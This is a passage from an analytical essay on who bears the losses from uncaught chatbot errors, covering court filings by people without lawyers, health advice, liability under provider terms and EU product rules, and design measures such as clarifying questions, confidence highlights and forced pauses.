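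Plaintiffs with flagged complaints did worse in court. Among finished cases, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others, and 47.8% of the flagged ones ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39.0% of the others. When a judgment clearly favored one side, plaintiffs with flagged complaints won 6.4% of the time and other plaintiffs won 8.4%, but this difference means very little because only 47 flagged cases got that far.

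Uncaught errors may explain this, but several other explanations also fit. People whose cases lawyers had turned down may be especially likely to ask a chatbot, and their cases may be weaker. AI may also have brought in people who would otherwise never have sued, and whose complaints needed more help. The flag is a guess based on writing style, and many recent cases are still open.

The figures also don't fit neatly with the idea that the poorest people are relying on AI in court. Plaintiffs who swear they can't afford the filing fee can ask the court to waive it, and Cohen-Sasson used these waivers as a sign of poverty. They appeared in 27.3% of flagged cases and 24.4% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Among all self-represented plaintiffs, the share with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release.

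Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, is one of the new self-filers. He and his son used AI to draft lawsuits. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes him calling it "a game changer" for someone with no legal training who speaks English as a second language. He has had some early success, but he is very different from user B.

For people with less money, the alternative to a flawed complaint or defence is often none at all. In Stanford Law School's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*, the law professor David Engstrom points out that many of them face banks, corporate landlords or the government. If an imperfect tool lets them take part in the case, Engstrom thinks policymakers should count that in its favour, but the loss identity leaves out such gains.

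### Asking a chatbot instead of a doctor

Seeing a doctor is a cross-check if the patient goes before acting on a chatbot's answer, and a fallback if the patient goes after the answer has turned out wrong. Someone who can't afford a doctor therefore has both a lower catch rate and a higher cost of an error, which are two terms of the identity.

For *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), KFF, a health research organisation, polled adults in the United States in late February and early March. It found that 32% had asked a chatbot for health information in the previous year. Most wanted quick advice, but 19% of these users called the cost of seeing a provider a major reason, and 18% said the same of not having a regular one, as KFF noted in a later poll. Both reasons were more common among younger and lower-income users. Texas 2036, a policy group, reported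 from the February and March poll that 40% of uninsured adults had used AI for health information, compared with 31% of insured adults.

In the later poll, covered in Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media for health*, higher-income and better-educated adults turned to AI for health advice more often. People short of money seem to ask less, but they are more likely to be asking because they can't get to a doctor. This roughly matches users A and B, though the gap between insured and uninsured people is only nine points.

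About 42% of people who had asked AI about physical health did not follow up with a doctor or other professional, and JUCM's *One-Third of Adults Use AI For Health, Avoiding Professional Care* puts the figure for mental health at 58%. Since 32% of adults had asked AI about health of any kind, at most about 13% of adults had asked about a physical problem and not followed up. Many of their problems must have been minor. An assistant principal who is short of time more than money told PBS that she asks ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot whether an ailment justifies taking time off to see a doctor, because she sometimes works 70 hours a week.

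KFF also found that most people who use AI or social media for health information are confident they can tell whether it is true, and suggested that this may be why few check it elsewhere. The experiments on spotting errors give little support for that confidence.

It is hard to say how much harm follows, because a poll can't establish which answers were wrong. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, people with chatbots chose the right level of care about as often as people with search engines and their other usual sources. The chatbot may therefore have done no harm to someone who would otherwise have typed the symptoms into Google, but that may not hold for someone who would otherwise have gone to a clinic. Two people in the experiment described a bleed around the brain in nearly the same words and received opposite advice. They would have been in very different danger if each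 had followed it.

Injuries from chatbot errors are unlikely to be recorded evenly. A case reaches a medical journal or an incident report only if the patient gets to a clinic and mentions the chatbot, and the doctor writes it down. This is less likely for people without a regular doctor, so those with the least other care to fall back on will be the hardest to find in the record.

### Benefits, tax and immigration

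Some of the most harmful errors a chatbot can make concern dealings with the state, such as whether someone qualifies for a disability payment, what to declare as income or when a visa appeal is due. There is much less evidence about these errors. Lee's British collection includes recent rulings from an immigration tribunal and a Scottish tax tribunal, and employment tribunals account for 24% of the entries, more than any other court or tribunal. The collection shows that invented citations reach these tribunals, but not how often, or whether anyone lost a visa because of one.

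Cohen-Sasson found that after ChatGPT's release, the share of plaintiffs without lawyers in US federal courts rose by 4.7 points in tax cases but fell by 2.3 points in Social Security cases and 3.7 points in immigration cases. However, officials make most decisions about benefits and visas, and those decisions never reach a federal court. Someone who believes a chatbot's wrong statement that she earns too much to claim benefits will not apply, so no office will have a file on her.

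### When someone else pays for the missed error

In the loss identity, the same person asks the question, checks the answer and bears the loss. When a professional uses the chatbot for a client, the number of errors that get through depends on the professional's catch rate, and the harm they cause depends on the client's fallback.

Lawyers have less reason to check for errors when their clients bear much of the loss. Suppose, again with mostly invented numbers, that a lawyer's draft has a one in twenty chance of containing an invented case, and that the court would notice half of the time. At the median payment of $3,000, skipping the check costs the lawyer $75 on average. A lawyer who thinks only of that penalty will skip a check that takes $200 worth of time. But if the court's discovery would also defeat the client's $20,000 claim, skipping costs the client another $500 on average, and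 the check is well worth making. Fear of professional discipline gives lawyers another reason to check, although only a fifth of the American entries about lawyers record any discipline.

In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the court struck out the plaintiffs' brief, which contained invented authorities, and permanently dismissed their claims. It also imposed $15,500 on the plaintiffs and one of their lawyers, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. The total later came to over $110,000, the largest that Vaquill found for an American case involving lawyers. Other breaches, including a false statement of the brief's length, also contributed to the outcome. The plaintiffs were in no position to notice the invented authorities or the false statement of length.

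Clients may never learn of subtler mistakes, because judges don't penalize a brief for being weaker than it should have been. An AI can cite a real case in support of a poor argument, or leave out the best one. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists arguments that "quietly hurt the client" alongside fake cases.

Uncaught errors can also harm the opposing party. In a Georgia divorce, a woman asked the trial court to reopen the judgment because she had not been properly notified of the case. The court refused in an order, apparently drafted by her husband's lawyer, that relied on nonexistent cases. Charlotin's entry for the case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, records that the appeal court sent it back and imposed a $2,500 penalty. The wife had used no AI, as far as the record shows, and got the refusal overturned only because she could appeal. In a Canadian dispute,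 a person who had shared an intimate image without the other party's consent relied on an invented version of a statute. Neither had a lawyer, so the victim had to answer the invented law alone. The tribunal awarded an extra 1,000 Canadian dollars for the time taken up by irrelevant material.

Large organisations can absorb such costs more easily, but the amounts add up. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* describes a self-represented plaintiff suing the internet company Verisign, who filed a 456-page appeal brief to contest the dismissal of his case and a $66,000 award of lawyers' fees. Someone has to read it all, though most of it repeated his earlier motions, and the trial judge had already found invented citations in at least two of those. In Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*, a federal judge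 in New York says she has seen better pleadings from people without lawyers, but also a response that seemed sensible until she found that its cases didn't exist.

Public officials make this mistake too. A senior prosecutor in England cited a precedent that did not exist to the High Court in 2026, and the *Guardian* understood that it came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to an article quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). A good defence lawyer might catch such an error, but a defendant without a lawyer would have to doubt the prosecutor, find a legal database and know how to search it.

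When a doctor relies on a wrong AI answer, the patient is in the same position as a lawyer's client, but no opposing lawyer reads the doctor's notes for mistakes. Known cases will therefore be a much smaller share of all cases in medicine than in law.

### Errors that leave no record

Most of the evidence comes from courts because other people there do the checking. An opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to look up a doubtful case, and a judge or clerk may do so too. Most other settings have no such reader, so an invented citation in a complaint enters a public database, while a wrong rule in a letter to a landlord goes unrecorded.

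Even within the courts, the list covers only one kind of error. The woman who believed that she had thirty days would not be on it, because she cited nothing false. She filed a week late, and the docket would show at most a default, as it would if she had lost the papers or been ill. Her loss could easily exceed the fines in most of the cases that Charlotin has collected.

Many of these errors may go unrecorded. Since ChatGPT's release, people without lawyers have started about 25,700 federal civil cases a year, based on Cohen-Sasson's quarterly average, while the entire American list had 885 entries for such people by October 2026, including those from state courts. In Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection cases, show signs of AI-assisted writing, according to a Stanford study described in KQED's *AI Is Drafting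 More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. Either invented citations are now rare in those documents, as Charlotin believes, or judges mention only some of them.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns education. Charlotin records whether a person had a lawyer but not how much schooling they had. KFF asks about income and insurance but not which answers were wrong or what harm they did. Cohen-Sasson has the outcomes of cases, but the only clue to who brought them is the fee waiver. The Google manager's case shows that lacking a lawyer is a poor proxy for having little schooling. User B is a plausible example, but few studies link a user's education to a measured loss, so it remains unproved that less educated people lose more from chatbot errors.

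To learn who is harmed by uncaught errors, researchers would need to follow people with different amounts of schooling for months, keep their chatbot conversations, and later find out which wrong answers they acted on and how those answers harmed them. Courts could provide a small part of this evidence much sooner by asking everyone who files late where they got the deadline they relied on.

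## Who the law holds responsible for an uncaught error

If the woman who filed a week late loses her case and asks the chatbot's provider to pay for the loss, the provider will probably reply that when she opened her account, she agreed to check the chatbot's answers herself.

### What users agree to

Outside Europe, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) state, "You must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case". Users also agree to use the answers at their "sole risk" and not as a substitute for professional advice. Anthropic's consumer terms state that people "should not rely on any Outputs or Actions without independently confirming their accuracy", and warn that detail can make a wrong answer look right. Taken literally, Anthropic's wording requires people to cross-check everything they act on, even a recipe. Very few do, judging by how seldom Google's users open the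 sources of an AI summary.

These two companies are typical. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) compared the November 2025 terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat. No provider gave any assurance of accuracy, even to paying customers, and all six made users liable for what the chatbot produced, particularly when a third party complained about it.

The user's duty to check matters mainly as a defence for the AI provider. Someone who sues over false information given carelessly usually has to show that it was reasonable to rely on it, which is hard to argue after agreeing not to do so. The short on-screen warnings that chatbots can make mistakes are not a contract, but they probably weaken a claim in the same way.

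OpenAI's terms also limit what a successful claimant can recover. The most OpenAI has to pay in total is $100 or what the user paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is more, so someone paying $20 a month could get at most $240. The terms exclude "consequential" losses, and a court might well put a lost lawsuit in that category. Users give up class actions, so a thousand people who lost $150 each could not sue together. Users also have to take disputes to a private arbitrator, unless they opt out within 30 days or use a small claims court. These limits apply only as far as local law allows.

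OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* give users more protection. They contain the same duty to check, but the company promises "reasonable skill and care", accepts responsibility for losses it could reasonably have foreseen, and lets people sue in their local courts. The $100 limit applies only to business use. A shopkeeper in Lyon therefore has more protection when she asks about her divorce than when she asks about her shop's lease.

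Pandit and colleagues argue that even terms like these may be unfair under EU consumer law, because providers make users responsible for the output of a system that users can neither inspect nor control. A court would have to decide that, and might take into account that users can still choose whether to act on an answer.

### An airline that had to honour its chatbot's advice

The best-known case about a chatbot's wrong advice is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought tickets at full price and applied within a week. Air Canada refused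 because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct rule.

The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was wrong, that the airline had been careless in making it, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people, which the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called "a remarkable submission". Rivers considered the chatbot simply part of the website. Air Canada also pointed out that the right answer was one click away. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

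Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. By the decision's own figures, the damages should have been $670.88. Rivers made two $10 mistakes in adding up the fares, and both reduced Moffatt's award. In one of them, he replaced Moffatt's correct sum with a wrong one.

The decision has limited reach. Business Law Today notes that it does not come from a court. It also leaves open how well a disclaimer would have worked, because Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never filed a copy of them. And an airline has special authority on its own fares, which a general chatbot lacks when it answers a question about a federal court's deadlines.

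A business that builds its customer service on a general model probably can't make the model's developer pay for an error either. Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, the business is solely responsible for evaluating the output.

### Suits against the providers of general AI systems

So far, the successful claims against providers have come mainly from people whom an AI described falsely, not from people who acted on a false answer. In Munich, two publishing companies sued Google because its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, linked them to scams. On 28 May, the court banned Google from repeating the allegations, including that the companies lured customers into unwanted subscriptions (LG München I, 2026). PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* puts the possible fine at up to €250,000 per violation.

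German law had long treated a search engine as only a guide to other people's pages. The judges decided that AI Overviews were different because Google's system wrote new statements, some of which appeared in none of its sources. They added that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue.

Google replied that most people know AI summaries are unreliable and can check the links (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). The court held that readers' ability to check did not excuse a summary that made sense on its own and gave no hint of doubt. It also observed that Google was describing its own feature as largely untrustworthy. In Pew's browsing records, people almost never followed such links, which supports the court on this point. Google announced an appeal in June. The judgment is a temporary injunction, so it stops the false claims but does not compensate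 anyone who believed them.

American courts have not settled who is responsible for an uncaught AI error. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described to a journalist as accused of embezzlement. The judge relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings, and the journalist had not believed the claim. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck continue his suit against Google, whose older chatbot Bard had allegedly accused him of sexual assault. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), the judge applied ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately biased the model against him, and says he learned this from the chatbot. He dropped a similar case against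 Meta.

A person in Starbuck's position has an advantage over the woman with the court papers. He never had a chance to check the answers that other people received, so nobody can blame him for not checking them.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU has rewritten its law on defective products to cover software. The new rules apply to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A chatbot released earlier stays under the old rules until its provider modifies it substantially, and courts may have to decide whether replacing the underlying model counts as a substantial modification.

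The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, whether or not customers pay for the system. Manufacturers are liable even if they were not at fault. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A warning is not enough to make an unsafe product safe, and no contract term can limit the manufacturer's liability. OpenAI's "sole risk" clause would therefore have no effect on losses that the directive covers.

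Proving a defect inside a language model could be impossible for an ordinary person, so the directive eases the burden in several ways:

- Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company hand over relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
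- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes the causal link.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the person only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. They don't have to explain how the AI works.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though that would be hard to argue for confabulation, one of the best-known faults of chatbots.

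The directive covers only certain kinds of loss, and purely financial loss is not one of them. The examples below assume that the person can prove a defect.

| What happens after a wrong answer | Kind of loss | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| A patient with a bleed around the brain stays in bed | Injury, including lost income | Yes |
| A homeowner follows bad instructions and floods her kitchen | Private property | Yes |
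| A user runs a command that wipes his family photos | Private data | Yes, unless he can restore them at no cost |
| A freelancer runs the same command and loses a client's files | Data used for work | No |
| A defendant misses a court deadline and loses | Money only | No |
| A parent wrongly believes she earns too much for a benefit | Money only | No |

A missed benefit and a lost case therefore both fall outside the directive. People can still sue under national contract or negligence law, but without the directive's help with proof. The same gap exists for AI agents, which act for the user. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

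Even an injured patient could have trouble claiming under the directive, which treats software as a product but excludes information, such as the content of e-books. A provider could argue that a wrong medical answer is information, like a mistake in a medical handbook. The patient could reply that no author wrote the answer, and that it came from software running as its developer built it. The patient's argument seems stronger, because the directive names AI systems and makes manufacturers liable for unexpected behaviour, but no court has yet been able to apply the new text.

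The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded its return in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules. The charger is a poor example of what is missing, because the new product rules already cover exploding chargers but don't protect people who lose only money.

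### Who should carry the duty to check

The argument for leaving the duty with users is that only they decide whether to act on an answer, and only they know whether it is for a pub quiz or a court filing. A user also has less reason to avoid mistakes if someone else pays for them. The office worker checked answers about a tax credit because a check that cost $5 saved her $10 on average. If the provider refunded every loss, she would gain nothing by checking and would stop, even though checking costs less than the losses it prevents. Courts already hold people responsible when they file cases that a chatbot invented.

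This incentive works only on people who can respond to it. The care worker sensibly skipped the same check because, for him, it wasn't worth making, even though he bore the whole loss. Holding him responsible determined who bore the loss but didn't make him more careful. People who trust fluent prose don't respond much either, because they don't expect an error.

One argument for holding providers responsible is that they can prevent an error for many users at once. Suppose 100,000 people a year ask a chatbot about the same deadline, and 5% get a wrong answer that costs them $200. If everyone checks, at $5 each, they spend $500,000 a year. If the provider could connect the chatbot to the courts' published rules for $50,000, it would prevent the same errors for a tenth of the price. If it left the errors uncorrected and paid for the losses instead, the bill would be $1 million, or $10 per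 user, and no user would be left with a $200 loss. This would be a form of insurance, worth most to people least able to absorb the loss. The Munich judges reasoned partly in this way, since Google alone controlled the system and could compare its summaries with their sources.

The numbers fit an error about a court deadline, which every court publishes. They fit the Kenyan shopkeepers' case much less well, because no provider could have known which discounts their margins allowed. Providers might also respond to liability by refusing legal and medical questions or dropping free plans. Someone with a lawyer would hardly notice, but someone with no other source of advice would lose the right answers along with the wrong ones.

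The EU directive lets a court divide responsibility by reducing compensation when the injured person was also at fault. If the same rule applied to the office worker's lost money, and a court cut her refund by 60% because checking would have been easy, an unchecked answer would cost her $6 on average. The $5 check would be worthwhile again, and the care worker could still get a full refund. In practice, though, a court would have to find out how hard the check was for each person, which would cost far more than the loss in dispute. It might just ask what a reasonable person would have done.

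Compensation also goes only to people who claim it. Moffatt noticed the error, had a screenshot, wrote to the airline for months and won without a lawyer. The parent who wrongly believes she earns too much for a benefit will never seek compensation, however generous the law is. Provider liability would help her only if it led to fewer errors, but a company that pays for the mistakes people report has most reason to fix those.

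## Whether better design can close the gap

A company can reduce the harm from its chatbot's mistakes by making them rarer or easier to catch. Either change can help everyone and still widen the gap between skilled users and the rest. If a new feature helps skilled users catch 80% of mistakes instead of 60%, and other users 40% instead of 30%, the gap grows from 30 points to 40.

This can happen even when the feature works equally well for everyone who uses it. For example, a "check this" button that adds 25 points to the catch rate of anyone who presses it would produce those figures if 80% of skilled users and 40% of the others pressed it.

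### Improvements that widen a gap

Public health researchers call this an *intervention-generated inequality*. *What types of interventions generate inequalities?*, by Lorenc, Petticrew and colleagues, collected 12 systematic reviews that compared how well health measures worked for people of higher and lower socioeconomic status. Evidence from 18 studies indicated that media campaigns against smoking helped better-off people more. Folic acid, a vitamin that lowers the risk of some birth defects, allows a more direct comparison because health services promoted it in several ways. Printed leaflets and a national campaign did more for better-off people, a campaign with an extra component aimed at particular groups worked equally well for both, and free supplements did more for people on low incomes. However, each of these folic acid results comes from a single study.

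The pattern fits a common view in public health that measures asking individuals to learn or change something are more likely to widen inequality than measures that change prices, supplies or working conditions. Lorenc and colleagues call their support for this view tentative, and some of their evidence contradicts it. Workplace smoking bans, which don't depend on people reading anything, widened inequalities in smoking. Higher tobacco prices narrowed inequalities by income and occupation but widened them by education.

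For chatbots, warning users that answers may be wrong is most like the leaflet, and giving correct answers in the first place is most like the free supplement. Most design ideas fall between the two.

Veinot, Mitchell and Ancker argue in *Good intentions are not enough* that health software is especially prone to this problem. Their model, summarised in *mHealth Technology Design and Evaluation for Early Childhood Health Promotion*, identifies four points where inequality can enter: who has access to a tool, who takes it up, who keeps using it, and who it works for. The button above fails at the second point. *Digital health interventions for promoting adults lifestyle behaviors*, a synthesis of earlier reviews, found that people with less education and income consistently took part less in digital health programmes and dropped out more. It warns against attributing this to poor motivation,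 because few of the reviews reported whether anyone had adapted the programmes to these users.

### Chatbots that ask first

A chatbot that asked "Which court sent you the papers?" would have told the woman with the deadline the one thing she didn't know, that the court matters. A lawyer would gain nothing from the question because she would have named the court anyway. Clarifying questions should therefore narrow the gap in prompting skill, and users only have to reply, without pressing a button.

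People seem to like chatbots that ask them questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash trained to draw out missing details about a health problem. It showed its best answer so far in one column and its questions in another. In the main comparison, 130 Americans discussed a health question of their own with both this version and the ordinary one, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated the questioning version more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation. In earlier interviews, participants valued the questions even when these delayed the answer by several turns. But the researchers did not check whether the answers were more accurate, and feeling well understood is a poor guide to accuracy.

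An assistant that asks clarifying questions may make its errors harder to catch. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. Everyone received one sound answer and two that each broke a requirement stated in the instructions. Those who had been asked questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent less time reading the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were most likely to miss a mistake on a point the assistant had asked about. A person who has just said she wants to install the lock herself may notice that the answer respects this and overlook that the lock will arrive too late.

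Clarifying questions can therefore lower both the error rate and the share of errors that users catch. The experiment measured only the second effect, because the researchers planted the same number of mistakes for both groups. Whether users end up missing more errors overall depends partly on how many they caught before. If questions cut the wrong answers from 10 in 100 to 6, someone who used to catch 40% of errors misses no more than before, even if she stops catching any. Someone who used to catch 80% misses more if her catch rate falls below about 67%. On these invented figures, the most skilled users have the most to lose, so the gap would shrink, partly at their expense.

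### Symptom checkers and chatbots

Long before chatbots became popular, symptom checkers were asking users a series of questions about their symptoms, then giving likely causes and advice on how soon to get help. In March 2024, researchers in Berlin compared one of the better ones, Ada, with ChatGPT in a randomised trial of 600 people in Germany. Each person read a real patient's written description of symptoms and decided whether the case needed emergency care, a doctor or only care at home. They then saw advice from one of the tools and decided again. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

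| Type of case | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2 | 64.5 | 54.8 | 54.2 |
| Emergency | 63.6 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 90.9 |
| Needs a doctor | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| Care at home | 13.1 | 36.9 | 16.3 | 8.1 |

The difference came almost entirely from the cases that people could have treated at home. Ada helped people recognise these, while ChatGPT made them even more likely to see a doctor unnecessarily. The large rises for emergencies could be due to chance, because so few people read an emergency case.

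The trial doesn't show that asking questions was Ada's advantage. The researchers entered the symptoms into both tools themselves and showed participants only the results, so participants didn't have to write prompts. ChatGPT had the patient's whole description and still gave advice that didn't help. Interviews with 24 other people suggest one reason. When some of them got a long list of possible causes, or advice that contradicted their first impression, they stopped weighing it and decided to see a doctor quickly. The trial didn't report results by education.

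A later study, *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026), followed 1,470 adults who were worried about their own health and used Ada through the app of Portugal's largest private health network. A panel of doctors judged that about 30% planned a suitable level of care before using Ada, and 35% did straight afterwards. But among those whose visits the panel could rate, 64% ended up with suitable care.

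Most of the improvement therefore came after people had read the advice and said what they meant to do. The app then offered a button leading to services such as a video appointment. If the button made the difference, it worked like the free supplements, by replacing a decision about where to go with one tap. But symptoms also change within two weeks, and the study had no comparison group. The participants were unusual too, since all were using a private provider's app. The network invited 33,746 people, and fewer than one in twenty enrolled. The researchers found out what 721 of those who enrolled did.

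Ada's results also don't carry over to symptom checkers in general. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that these apps gave the right advice between 11.5% and about 90% of the time. In *Symptom checkers*, Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026) consider most of the research prone to bias and want studies to recruit people at home before they fall ill instead of using written cases. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of who benefits, included only four studies, all of tools that follow fixed rules.

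Chatbots have changed since 2024, but their advice on when to seek care was still poor in some recent tests. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), an experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the consumer tool ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suited to home treatment. Chatbots did better in a much smaller test. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) compared GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and NHS 111, the British health service's online symptom checker, on ten invented cases, too few to show which tool is safer. Both chatbots recognised all five emergencies but sometimes recommended emergency care without need in the other cases. NHS 111 underrated one emergency and was right about all five of the others.

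*CARE-Bench* also describes a layout problem. In reply to a vague question about dizziness, one chatbot combined self-care advice, warnings about when to get urgent care, and a request for more information. All of it may be accurate, but readers have to work out which part applies to them, and people with little medical knowledge will find that hardest. A symptom checker, by contrast, ends with one recommendation. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* quotes Marvin Kopka, a Berlin researcher who sees more potential in language models built into such tools than in open chat windows.

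### Rewriting the prompt

A developer can also have software improve a prompt before the model answers it. This takes no extra effort from the user, so it should help people who write poor prompts more than people who write good ones. Two experiments described earlier offer some support for this. Combining scattered messages into one request recovered much of the accuracy that models lost over a long conversation, and removing irrelevant personal details made answers more equal between groups.

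Added instructions can also help. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, Kopka and Feufel tested three prompts on ten ChatGPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, using 45 real patients' descriptions. When simply asked for a recommendation, the models gave the right one 63.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 67.6% when the prompt told them to reason as experienced people do in familiar situations, by recognising a pattern and then imagining how the obvious action would turn out. It rose to 66.7% when the prompt told them to form a first explanation and revise it against the evidence. For cases suited to home care, these two prompts raised accuracy from 13.4% to 29.8% and 24.6% respectively, with no loss on the other cases.

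Most people, whatever their schooling, would never think of such instructions, but a health app could add them to every question without the user knowing. The experiment involved no users, though, and the Berlin trial gives reason to doubt that readers would get the full benefit of a four-point gain in the model's advice.

Rewriting also can't restore a fact that the user left out. Software that tidied up the woman's question about her deadline would have had to guess the court, and she wouldn't have known that anything was missing. It could have asked her which court, or the answer could have given both deadlines, twenty-one days in federal court and thirty in California's state courts, and told her that the court's name is at the top of the summons. She could then have found the right deadline just by reading the summons.

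### Marking doubtful answers

Developers try to help people spot errors by giving them some of the doubt an expert would feel. They can have the chatbot express uncertainty in words, show a confidence score, or highlight the passages most likely to be wrong.

Highlighting likely errors could help people who don't know the subject. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' hidden probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers did, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1 compared with the readers' 0.3. If both flagged 10% of the true answers, the models would flag about 39% of the false ones and the readers about 16%. The nurse who judged answers about medicines flagged 80% of the false ones, so she needs the help much less. If highlights exposed 39% of the errors each person missed, they would raise the ordinary reader's catch rate by about 33 percentage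 points and the nurse's by 8.

This calculation covers only the signal, and people may not act on it. The calculation also comes from older models and from questions the researchers chose because the models were unsure. Highlights would not flag errors that a model makes with high internal confidence, and readers might assume that unmarked passages are guaranteed to be correct.

Evidence from users is less encouraging. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested a display that stated how confident an AI was whenever it was unsure. People did no better with it than with an explanation alone. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which chatbots that expressed uncertainty in the first person ("I'm not sure") made people rely on them less. But relying less on every answer makes people more cautious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. To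 help with that, a warning has to appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

Explanations seem the worst of these designs for readers who can't judge them. In the Steyvers experiment, long explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which explanations led people to accept more advice, both correct and incorrect.

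### Sources and forced pauses

Citations should make cross-checking easier by shortening the search for a second source. Zheng and colleagues report an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources helped people reject wrong answers, though both sources and explanations made them less willing to ask follow-up questions. Outside experiments, few people open the links. A factual mistake is also easy to miss even when the evidence is provided. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?*, 21 people each judged one answer that broke a stated requirement and one that contradicted its supporting source. Six noticed the broken requirement, and one noticed the contradiction.

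When built-in web search works, it reduces the number of wrong answers, as it did for medical questions in *HalluHard*, so it helps even people who never open a link.

A stronger measure is to make people stop before they accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 Americans, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the food highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some people saw the suggestion at once, with an explanation or a confidence score. Others had to make their own choice first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table gives the percentage of correct choices when the AI was wrong, with people divided into halves by how much they said they enjoyed effortful thinking.

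| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which food to remove, everyone | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| – enjoy effortful thinking more | | 8 | 29 |
| – enjoy it less | | 9 | 26 |
| Both choices right, everyone | 18 | 3 | 9 |
| – enjoy effortful thinking more | | 2 | 11 |
| – enjoy it less | | 3 | 6 |

The pauses recovered a little under half of what people had lost by having a mistaken AI to rely on. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, and that forced pauses might therefore widen gaps. The evidence for this is limited. On the simpler choice, the half of participants who enjoyed such thinking more gained 21 points and the other half gained 17. On the full task, only the first half's gain was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the two gains differed. Enjoying thinking is also not the same as being educated,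 and the study couldn't examine education because 86% of participants had a college degree or were studying for one.

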